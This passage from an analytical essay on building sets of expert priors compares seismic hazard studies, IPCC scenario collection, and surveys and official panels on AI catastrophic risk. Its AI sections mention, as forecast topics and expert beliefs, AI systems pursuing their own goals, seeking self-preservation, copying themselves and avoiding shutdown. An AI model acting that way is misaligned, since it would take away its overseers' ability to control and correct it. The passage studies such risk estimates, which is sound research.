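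Sponsors may prefer a low hazard estimate. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes a sponsor that has already picked a reactor design certified for a certain strength of shaking. The people building the logic tree might be tempted to keep the hazard below that strength. Once work begins, the sponsor is therefore allowed to intervene only over matters such as the schedule and the products it needs. The commission also recommends rescaling early results to hide the actual strength of shaking, so that the team can see which disputes matter without seeing whether the plant would pass.

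The technical integrator runs the scientific work. At Level 3, the integrator is a team, with a leader, that assesses the models, builds the tree and takes responsibility for it. At Level 4, a "technical facilitator/integrator" guides the separate evaluators and combines their trees, normally with equal weights. Integrators also select the other experts, which gives them a great deal of power over membership. For a 1996 study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the panel of ten came from 70 candidates.

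Each proponent argues for one model, usually their own. They present it at a workshop and answer challenges, but have no say in its weight. If a proponent can't attend, the integrator must make sure the team still hears that view. Evaluators sometimes act as proponents for an announced session and then go back to evaluating. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that some people who did this later recommended against their own models.

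Evaluators have the hardest job because they must set their own views aside, judge everyone's models, and produce a distribution that covers all the interpretations worth taking seriously. Someone who expects weak shaking still has to give proper weight to credible models that predict strong shaking. Since every evaluator is supposed to cover the full range, Hanks and colleagues say the integrator doesn't need to recruit the right number of people from each camp. They add that experts who made their reputations by insisting they were right and others were wrong do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators.

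This approach depends on people being able to represent views they reject. A US National Research Council panel examined the committee's work in *Review of Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997). In the *Summary and Conclusions*, the panel welcomed the separate roles but was not sure that experts could assess the views of a whole community. It would be safer to recruit evaluators from several camps anyway. The 2018 guidance moves in that direction by calling for team members with different perspectives and advising against letting one organization dominate.

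Peer reviewers follow the study from the beginning, while there is still time to correct it. They can name a model or proponent that the team has overlooked. They judge whether the team considered the full range of models and justified its choices, even if the reviewers would have chosen differently. The review ends with a letter stating whether the study met these standards.

### What the tree should represent

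The evaluators try to capture the "center, body and range" of expert interpretation. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the span between the distribution's upper and lower limits.

In 1997, the committee wanted this distribution to represent the "informed technical community", meaning the views that specialists would hold if they all had the study's data and had taken part in its discussions. Nobody can poll this community because, as Hanks and colleagues explain, it has no members when a study begins, and by the end its only identifiable members are the study's evaluators.

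The old phrase still appears in a section heading of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). The goal in the 2018 guidance is to represent the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations".

The new wording affects how the team treats outliers. If the tree describes what informed scientists think, a view's weight should match the share of them who would accept it. But a team describing what the evidence can support can't set weights just by counting supporters. It could drop a rarely held view as indefensible, or give it 20 percent because of strong new data.

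The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tells teams not to include an indefensible model at a low weight just to look inclusive. In the earlier example, the catastrophe would cost 1,000 and the precaution costs 30. If a team puts 99 percent of a tree's weight on a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and the last 1 percent on a model it can't defend, in which catastrophe is certain, the expected loss is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9. About half of that comes from the indefensible model. With three such branches at 1 percent each, the expected loss would be 39.7 and the precaution would be worth buying. A maxmin chooser, who ignores the weights, would buy it with only one such branch.

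The commission also warns against too narrow a range, because people tend to underestimate uncertainty and the published models may not cover everything that could be true. Evaluators can therefore build new models to widen the range.

A finished tree is a reasonable starting point for a list of maxmin priors, because every branch should have passed a yes-or-no test. But past trees have had around 10²⁰ possible paths, and Hanks and colleagues suggest cutting branches that hardly affect the hazard. A branch with a small weight can contain the binding prior even if it has little effect on the mean, so a maxmin chooser should look at the tree before anyone prunes it.

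### Which models get a hearing

Integrators need a way to decide which models deserve a proponent. Hanks and colleagues call a model credible if it is published, often cited, and used by other researchers. They allow two rare exceptions, for a promising model that the field hasn't had time to check and for a highly controversial model that is "too visible to ignore".

This test is easy to apply, and it is hard to manipulate because it doesn't depend on what a model predicts. But it measures acceptance, which is only loosely related to accuracy. A model with public code can gain users because it is convenient, as some climate models have. A new camp has few citations and users, even if its evidence is good. The farmer's expert C, whose forecast is based on a new theory of ocean currents, would probably need one of the exceptions.

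The exception for visible models guarantees only that a model will be discussed at the workshop. The evaluators can still leave it out afterward if they document why. But Rezai and van der Ploeg included the climate-denial module in their set because many people hold that view. The SSHAC approach seems better because it shows critics why the team rejected a popular view and does not let popularity determine the result.

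### Familiar experts and untestable results

There are few suitable experts. According to Hanks and colleagues, several dozen people in the United States know ground-motion modeling well, but only five or six are acknowledged leaders. These leaders had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years or more. Agreement between two studies that use many of the same experts is weak evidence that either study is right.

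SSHAC workshops encourage experts to challenge each other and revise their answers, whereas conventional surveys try to keep the answers independent. Discussion may make the experts' errors more correlated, and experts with correlated errors provide less information than their number suggests. But it also lets experts catch each other's mistakes. That was probably worth the risk after Livermore, where several experts had given badly specified ranges.

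Researchers also have no way to check whether a tree has captured the right range. The best test would be to repeat the whole study with different experts and integrators, which Hanks and colleagues say nobody has done. Researchers did redo the Yucca Mountain volcano study in 2008, but with new data and the same facilitators. A study's leaders can prove to a regulator only that they followed a documented process and considered other views. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees that no quantitative test exists, and it doesn't promise to accept a study that follows every step.

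Hanks and colleagues are nevertheless convinced that Level 3 and 4 studies give the best possible results. They have a lot of experience, but two of the five had served on the original committee. The National Academies panel had urged that committee to show in detail how its recommendations followed from earlier hazard studies, but the final report cited only the Livermore and EPRI studies. The panel also found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data warranted, and suggested that combining opinions by judgment might work at least as well as using a formula.

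### Climate scenarios arrive by submission

No technical integrator decides which models enter a climate assessment. CMIP is open to any institution that can run its simulations, but it controls the experiments. Nappo explains in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026) that comparison projects within CMIP must follow strict rules about which questions they address and which simulations they submit.

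Working Group III, the part of the IPCC that assesses ways to cut emissions, has even less control over what it receives. It collects emission scenarios, most of which come from integrated assessment models. Each scenario describes one possible path for emissions, energy use and the economy, usually until 2100. Scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they aren't priors, but analysts such as Drouet and colleagues turn collections of them into probability distributions. Those distributions depend on who submitted the scenarios.

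The IPCC used to commission scenarios itself, including forty for a special report in 2000 that were meant to cover a wide variety of futures. The record of a 2005 workshop describes a potential conflict of interest if the IPCC both created and assessed scenarios, and many of the modelers were also members of Working Group III. The IPCC then limited itself to assessing scenarios that modeling teams volunteered. For a while it still supplied baselines, which describe emissions without new climate policies, but it had stopped by its Fifth Assessment Report.

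For the Sixth Assessment Report, the latest completed one, Working Group III applied two minimal tests to scenarios. A scenario had to report certain physical and economic quantities, and its figures had to be close enough to historical observations. The second test set acceptable ranges for emissions of the major greenhouse gases and for energy from sources such as fossil fuels, nuclear, solar and wind. Teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed. About 1,000 regional, national and sectoral scenarios went through a separate assessment.

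These tests can detect errors in how a model represents today's energy system, but a scenario that matches the record perfectly can still include almost any assumption about 2060. Working Group III said it was neutral on these assumptions. It also did not limit how many scenarios any one model could contribute, so four models ended up supplying two thirds of them.

The IPCC accepted nearly every scenario at the start, but Working Group III still selected among them later. It picked five to illustrate different ways of limiting warming, using a stricter historical test and its own judgment of which scenarios were relevant and consistent. It also scored scenarios by how unprecedented the required changes would be.

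### What the open call misses

Nappo argues that two gaps come from this lack of coordination as well as from the limits of the models. The first is a lack of variety among scenarios. Modelers often start from one of five standard storylines about how society might develop, and about 90 percent of the scenarios in the Sixth Assessment used the "middle-of-the-road" one. Most of the vetted scenarios had a world population of slightly over 9 billion in 2100, while the United Nations' median projection in 2019 was nearly 11 billion.

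Modelers may find the middle storyline the most plausible. A selection effect probably contributes too, because models less often produce scenarios that limit warming in a world of regional conflict or heavy fossil fuel use. If ten teams try to reach 1.5°C in a world of regional conflict and only two succeed, the database may receive the two successful scenarios and no record of the eight failures. The target would then look easier to reach than it was.

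Nappo thinks the main conclusions still hold, including the finding that emissions had to peak before 2025 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. The choice of strategy is less secure. A country might invest heavily in nuclear power because it works well in a cooperative world, and then be stuck with it in a divided one. A cautious decision maker has the most to lose from the missing scenarios, since they are likely to include the worst case for such a strategy.

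The second gap is between global scenarios and national decisions. One study that Nappo describes compared models of Brazil's energy future. The global models left out much about the country's established biofuel industry, while a regional model left out savings that depended on what happened elsewhere. Assessing matched global and national scenarios would help, but Working Group III can't count on teams submitting them. Nappo concludes that the current approach serves some users better than others. Treaty negotiators, for example, mainly need to know what a global target requires, but governments also have to plan for the possibility that cooperation fails.

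Former Working Group III authors have proposed two reforms. In 2023, Peters and colleagues suggested a governing body to oversee a series of comparison projects, with questions and rules settled before anyone submits. That body could require each project to cover several storylines, but it would also revive the worry that the IPCC was favoring certain policies. In 2024, Pirani and colleagues suggested opening the database while teams are still submitting and letting researchers vet the scenarios. Teams could then find and fill gaps, but they could also adjust their scenarios to match everyone else's. Nappo points out that agreement counts for more when teams submit without seeing each other's work. SSHAC workshops involve the same trade-off between filling gaps and keeping contributions independent.

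### Plans for the Seventh Assessment

The next assessment will use a looser system. The scientists writing the chapter on projected futures asked researchers to tell them about their scenarios, in an open letter that the research network EfD announced in *Sustainable future* (2026). They said the IPCC will not rely on a single scenario database and they must assess both quantitative and qualitative futures. That could help camps whose ideas don't fit the standard format. The IPCC's secretary, Abdalah Mokssit, asks in a letter for the underlying data to be archived so that authors can assess it, and lists several community databases as examples.

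One of these is the Scenario Compass Initiative. The *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, from the consortium of integrated assessment modelers (IAMC), describes it as an open database available to IPCC authors and other researchers. According to the *Supplementary Information* to a paper on the database, its organizers vetted every scenario and compared it with feasibility and sustainability criteria, including bioenergy use and food availability.

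The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* says that the organizers won't exclude any scenarios, even those that fail a check, but that some data may be labeled unfit for parts of the IPCC report. The IPCC authors will decide how to test for fitness and which scenarios to use. This has one advantage over a single pass-or-fail test, because a scenario with poor data on farming may still be useful for studying electricity. But the organizers say they can't fully predict the IPCC authors' tests. Unless the IPCC authors publish their criteria before examining the results, they will be choosing scenarios after seeing what each one implies.

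## Which views of AI risk the expert studies have sampled

Few people have built formal models of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so a prior set for AI risk usually starts with the probabilities people give when asked. Several research groups have collected these estimates, but they recruited different people, defined the catastrophe differently and worked in different years. Depending on whose estimates go into the set, its highest prior can be anywhere from 3 to 100 percent.

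### Who took part

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the fall of 2023, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people, or 15 percent, took the survey. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

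The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases, and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. Participants worked in teams and could earn money for persuading others. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 0.4 percent. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12 percent among experts and 2 percent among superforecasters.

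For its next project, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute sought out people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants spent eight weeks trying to work out why their forecasts differed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Their names came from the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

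The concerned and skeptical groups forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptical group's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning and got 111 responses. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the fellowship that supported the survey. Field asked how far people agreed with nine statements, such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". The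 answers can help identify camps, but they can't be used as the camps' priors because the survey didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got a median answer of 10 percent.

### The range each sample would give

| Sample | Event | Lowest prior | Highest prior |
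|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, group medians | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |
| XPT, group medians | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, final group medians | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI Impacts 2023, middle 90% of answers | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 0% | 70% |
| Language models, middle 90% of answers | Same as AI Impacts | 3.5% | 15.8% |

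In the earlier example, the event would cost 1,000 and a precaution would remove the risk. A maxmin chooser would pay up to 30 for the precaution if the priors came from the tournament's extinction medians, up to 200 if they came from the adversarial collaboration's medians, and up to 700 if they came from the middle 90 percent of answers to AI Impacts' survey.

Part of this difference comes from whether each prior represents a group or a person. A group's median doesn't show how worried its most worried members are, but if individual answers are used, one person can set the maximum. According to Kauk, AI Impacts' respondents gave answers from 0 to 100 percent, so a maxmin chooser who admitted all 1,321 answers as priors would treat the catastrophe as certain. A chooser who used only the median would have a single prior of 5 percent and no ambiguity.

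### Differences that come from recruitment

The concerned participants' starting median of 25 percent was about eight times the tournament experts' 3 percent. The event they forecast was slightly broader and half a year had passed, but the main reason for the difference is that the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly. The gap between 0.12 and 20 percent therefore comes partly from this selection, and it can't show how many experts hold either view. That matters less for maxmin, which ignores head counts.

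A self-selected audience can also answer the same question very differently. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, attendees answered a version of AI Impacts' question, and their median fell in the 40–60 percent bracket, compared with AI Impacts' 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, though the question, the answer format and the date also differed. Professionals can be self-selected too. In a February 2026 survey before a summit for leaders in work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

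Selection may also have affected the tournament. About 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. They suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might have raised their estimates, but nobody seems to have tested this.

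AI Impacts has a better defense against this criticism. Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, acknowledges in the *FAQ* that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond. But only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5 percent. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the overall median, but weaker evidence about the top of the range, which a few enthusiasts could supply.

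### Differences that come from wording

AI Impacts assigned its three extinction questions at random, so differences between the answers come from the wording or from chance:

| What AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment through, and when | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
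| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the question about control got the higher median and mean. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. An analyst who took the highest prior from the question about control and the lowest from another would mistake some of this wording effect for disagreement.

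The tournament's organizers found a far larger effect when they questioned college graduates. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who gave percentages.

AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents have this problem. It argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5. It also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher answers, even though they have presumably come across other small probabilities. These replies are reasonable, especially for answers of 10 or 50 percent, but they don't help much with the low end, where 0 percent could mean one in a thousand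 or one in a billion.

The studies also define the outcome differently. The tournament's extinction question leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines, while AI Impacts' question includes it. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of its respondents' probability is for literal extinction. Two experts with the same expectations could therefore give very different answers in the two studies.

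### Differences that come from the date

AI Impacts also asked the broadest question in 2022, when 149 people gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 15.7 percent. The answers had hardly changed a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, although respondents' combined forecast for when machines could outperform people at every task had moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers as a group evidently came to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

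The most recent evidence about changing views comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists, 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers can distinguish a change of mind from a change in who responds.

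In Wave 8, conducted in April and May 2026, panelists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups now give almost the same distribution. If a majority of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the median expert expects this to happen by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

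The published highlights give no probability of extinction, and a large impact may be a good one. Almost 70 percent of superforecasters and 57.5 percent of experts expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. So these results can't replace the tournament's extinction estimates of 0.4 and 3 percent. But they show that superforecasters have come to expect much more from AI since giving the 0.4 percent estimate, before ChatGPT, which is a reason to ask them again before using it.

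### Whether members of a camp answer independently

A camp's members may agree because each has examined the evidence, or because they trust each other. The adversarial collaboration offers some evidence for the second explanation. Its participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts, and one of the most informative for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mainly because a peer's change of mind would suggest surprising new information, and less because of pressure to conform. That is sensible, but it means an analyst who hears from all eleven members of a camp hears some of the evidence several times. Nobody has measured the correlation between their errors, but if it were 0.3, the eleven would be equivalent to fewer than three independent experts.

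Temperament may also affect the estimates. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases too. A general sense that the world is fragile or sturdy could explain this pattern more easily than evidence about AI could.

Language models' estimates fall in an especially narrow range. The middle 90 percent of Kauk's models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, and newer models varied even less. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgments, because the models have probably learned from published polls and similar training data. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters 18 percent of the time. Adding all 241 models to AI Impacts' 1,321 respondents would lower the mean from 16.2 to about 15.3 percent, mostly by counting human opinions a second time. A set of priors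 built only from the models would exclude the views of both camps in the adversarial collaboration.

AI Impacts' respondents answered without team discussions, so they probably influenced each other less than the tournament's participants did. But they attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so their 1,321 opinions aren't fully independent.

### Whether one number can stand for a worldview

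The adversarial collaboration tested several explanations for the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent. Each camp could summarize the other's arguments well, so poor communication wasn't the main explanation. The skeptics' median forecast was a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned camp's median was 88 percent, so the gap didn't come from skeptics thinking powerful AI was impossible.

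The concerned participants' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The camps also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

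The camps are much closer over longer periods. The concerned participants gave a median of 40 percent, and the skeptics 30 percent, for a group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. A set built from these answers would have two similar priors, whereas the priors from the answers for 2100 differ by a factor of about 170. Since the institute changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes, these figures don't show which change narrowed the gap more. They do show that the skeptics gave low forecasts for this century without believing that AI is harmless, and one skeptic said that a 1 percent risk is high.

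A single number also hides disagreement within a camp. The institute found that members of each camp disagreed about which dangers were most likely. Suppose two concerned experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. One attributes 16 points to AI systems pursuing their own goals and 4 to people misusing AI, and the other reverses these figures. A research program that costs 30 would halve the first risk. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000, the program is worth 80 by the first expert's estimate and 20 by the second's, so only the first would favor funding it. As in the solar study, each expert has to supply a forecast for every option.

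Field's survey suggests another gap in the usual two-camp list. Field found two clusters of opinion and calls them "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the tool cluster tend to think that AI systems won't have their own goals, that someone can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the agent cluster expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. They also know more safety research terms.

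These clusters don't correspond exactly to the skeptics and the concerned. In Field's sample, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about, and only 27 percent thought that existing methods could produce it. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration mostly expected powerful AI this century and doubted that disaster would quickly follow. Both views lead to a low risk estimate for 2100, but a breakthrough in AI capabilities would undermine the first much more than the second. A person who includes only one "skeptical" prior may miss this difference.

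The evidence for exactly two clusters is modest. Field's network diagram links beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, and many people could hold beliefs from both clusters. The comparison with safety researchers probably rests on only seven people, since their average score on each of the nine statements matches a whole number divided by seven. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, because the less concerned respondents knew fewer of its terms. But the skepticism could instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the risk implausible have less reason to read about it. In the adversarial collaboration, skeptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject barely changed their views.

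### What the forecasting record shows

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI progress by mid-2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
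| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The superforecasters would then fail Epstein and Schneider's likelihood-ratio test even at a lenient α of 0.02. But the results are not independent, because better language models helped produce all four. If the four are counted as one result, with an average probability of 24.6 percent from the experts and 9.7 percent from the superforecasters, the ratio is only about 2.5, and the superforecasters pass at a stricter α of 0.1.

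The superforecasters' medians were also closer to the truth on green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, though both groups were too optimistic. Over all 38 questions, the difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

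The conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts also came to expect faster progress. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both and later for the other 11. This shift is weaker evidence that the earlier forecasts were wrong than a missed forecast would be, because the new dates may be wrong too.

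LEAP's panelists may have underestimated AI progress in 2026. They forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

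In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. An analyst who admitted only the more accurate forecasters would therefore remove high and low estimates about equally.

One reason is that the camps make similar predictions about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. The worried participants also overestimated how much risk others would see, which fits this explanation. A more charitable explanation is that AI may become dangerous only after it surpasses humans, in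 which case someone who expects a catastrophe in 2060 has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2025.

Underestimating AI progress is still evidence against a forecast of low risk if that forecast depends on slow progress. It is weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would have dangerous goals or whether society would respond in time, the questions on which the skeptics and the concerned disagreed most. More of the tournament's questions, and most of those from the adversarial collaboration, will have answers in 2030. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI was capable of dangerous behavior such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

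## Who decides which AI risk views count

Anyone who answers a survey can give a view on AI risk, but governments hear mostly from members of official bodies. Two of these bodies publish international scientific assessments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit, and the other is a United Nations panel that issued its first report in July 2026. Both decide which camps are heard, though neither exists to supply a set of priors.

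### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. According to the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility, and a writing team of more than 30 people controls the text. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback, which the writers can decline. Civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also comment on a draft. The British government commissioned the report and provides its secretariat.

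The choice of writers therefore matters more than the choice of government nominees, but the report's account of its process gives no rule for choosing them. The people it lists do hold a wide range of views. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of human extinction, are senior advisers. Arvind Narayanan is also a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group. Both are computer scientists at Princeton who expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies.

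People who stress present harms have lost ground because the report's scope narrowed, which can reduce a camp's influence even if its members stay on the list. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly because other assessments cover the broader concerns.

The report describes some disagreements clearly, including one about jobs. Some economists expect modest effects, while others expect wages and employment to fall sharply if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. This helps someone building a set of priors identify the camps but not set the priors themselves,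 because the report gives no probabilities for either camp.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the Panel's FAQ, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions, between men and women, and between richer and poorer countries. The UN also gave "due consideration" to nominations from governments, and no country could have more than two members.

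The selection criteria did not include applicants' opinions of AI risk. This protects well against choosing people for their conclusions, but it also means the rules did not ensure that every camp was represented.

The Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's information office for Western Europe (UNRIC), records 117 votes in favor and two against, cast by the United States and Paraguay. The US representative called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because Russia's nominee helps manage a state-owned bank.

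The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 members, including employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Most of the others are academics, and not all are computer scientists. Sonia Livingstone, for example, studies children's rights online. The co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

The members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI had about three months from their first meeting to write the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its summary warns that catastrophic outcomes are possible if risk management doesn't keep up with AI, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The Panel's mandate is to document consensus and disagreement among scientists. The report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Near the end, it gives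 examples of questions that science can't yet answer with confidence, such as how AI will affect employment and how much it helps people make biological weapons. The chance of losing control of AI isn't among the examples, although experts' estimates of the most extreme outcomes differ enormously.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel smoothed over its disagreements. They also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much more space than the harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but argue that without a published method for choosing topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or who sits on the Panel.

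Other critics object to the definition of AI or to the rules. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the resolution creating the Panel didn't say how it would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, by contrast, all member governments meet to decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. At the February vote, Britain urged the Panel to agree on how it would handle disagreements and to publish what it decided.

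Panel members have to disclose their interests to the UN, but in July Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a reason to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, though they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

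The two assessments also share people and ideas. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are on the UN Panel. The Panel cites the Safety Report for one of its central ideas, that policymakers must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late. Agreement between the two should therefore count for much less than two independent opinions.

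### Five grounds for admission

Suppose a government wants advice from four kinds of people: those who expect a catastrophe, those who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, those who stress present harms such as fake sexual images, and company leaders with a financial stake in AI. It could admit people on any of five grounds. This table gives a rough idea of the results:

| Ground | Expect catastrophe | Expect gradual spread | Stress present harms | Company leaders |
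|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Computer scientists | Computer scientists, but few economists or historians | Computer scientists, but few lawyers or sociologists | Those with a research background |
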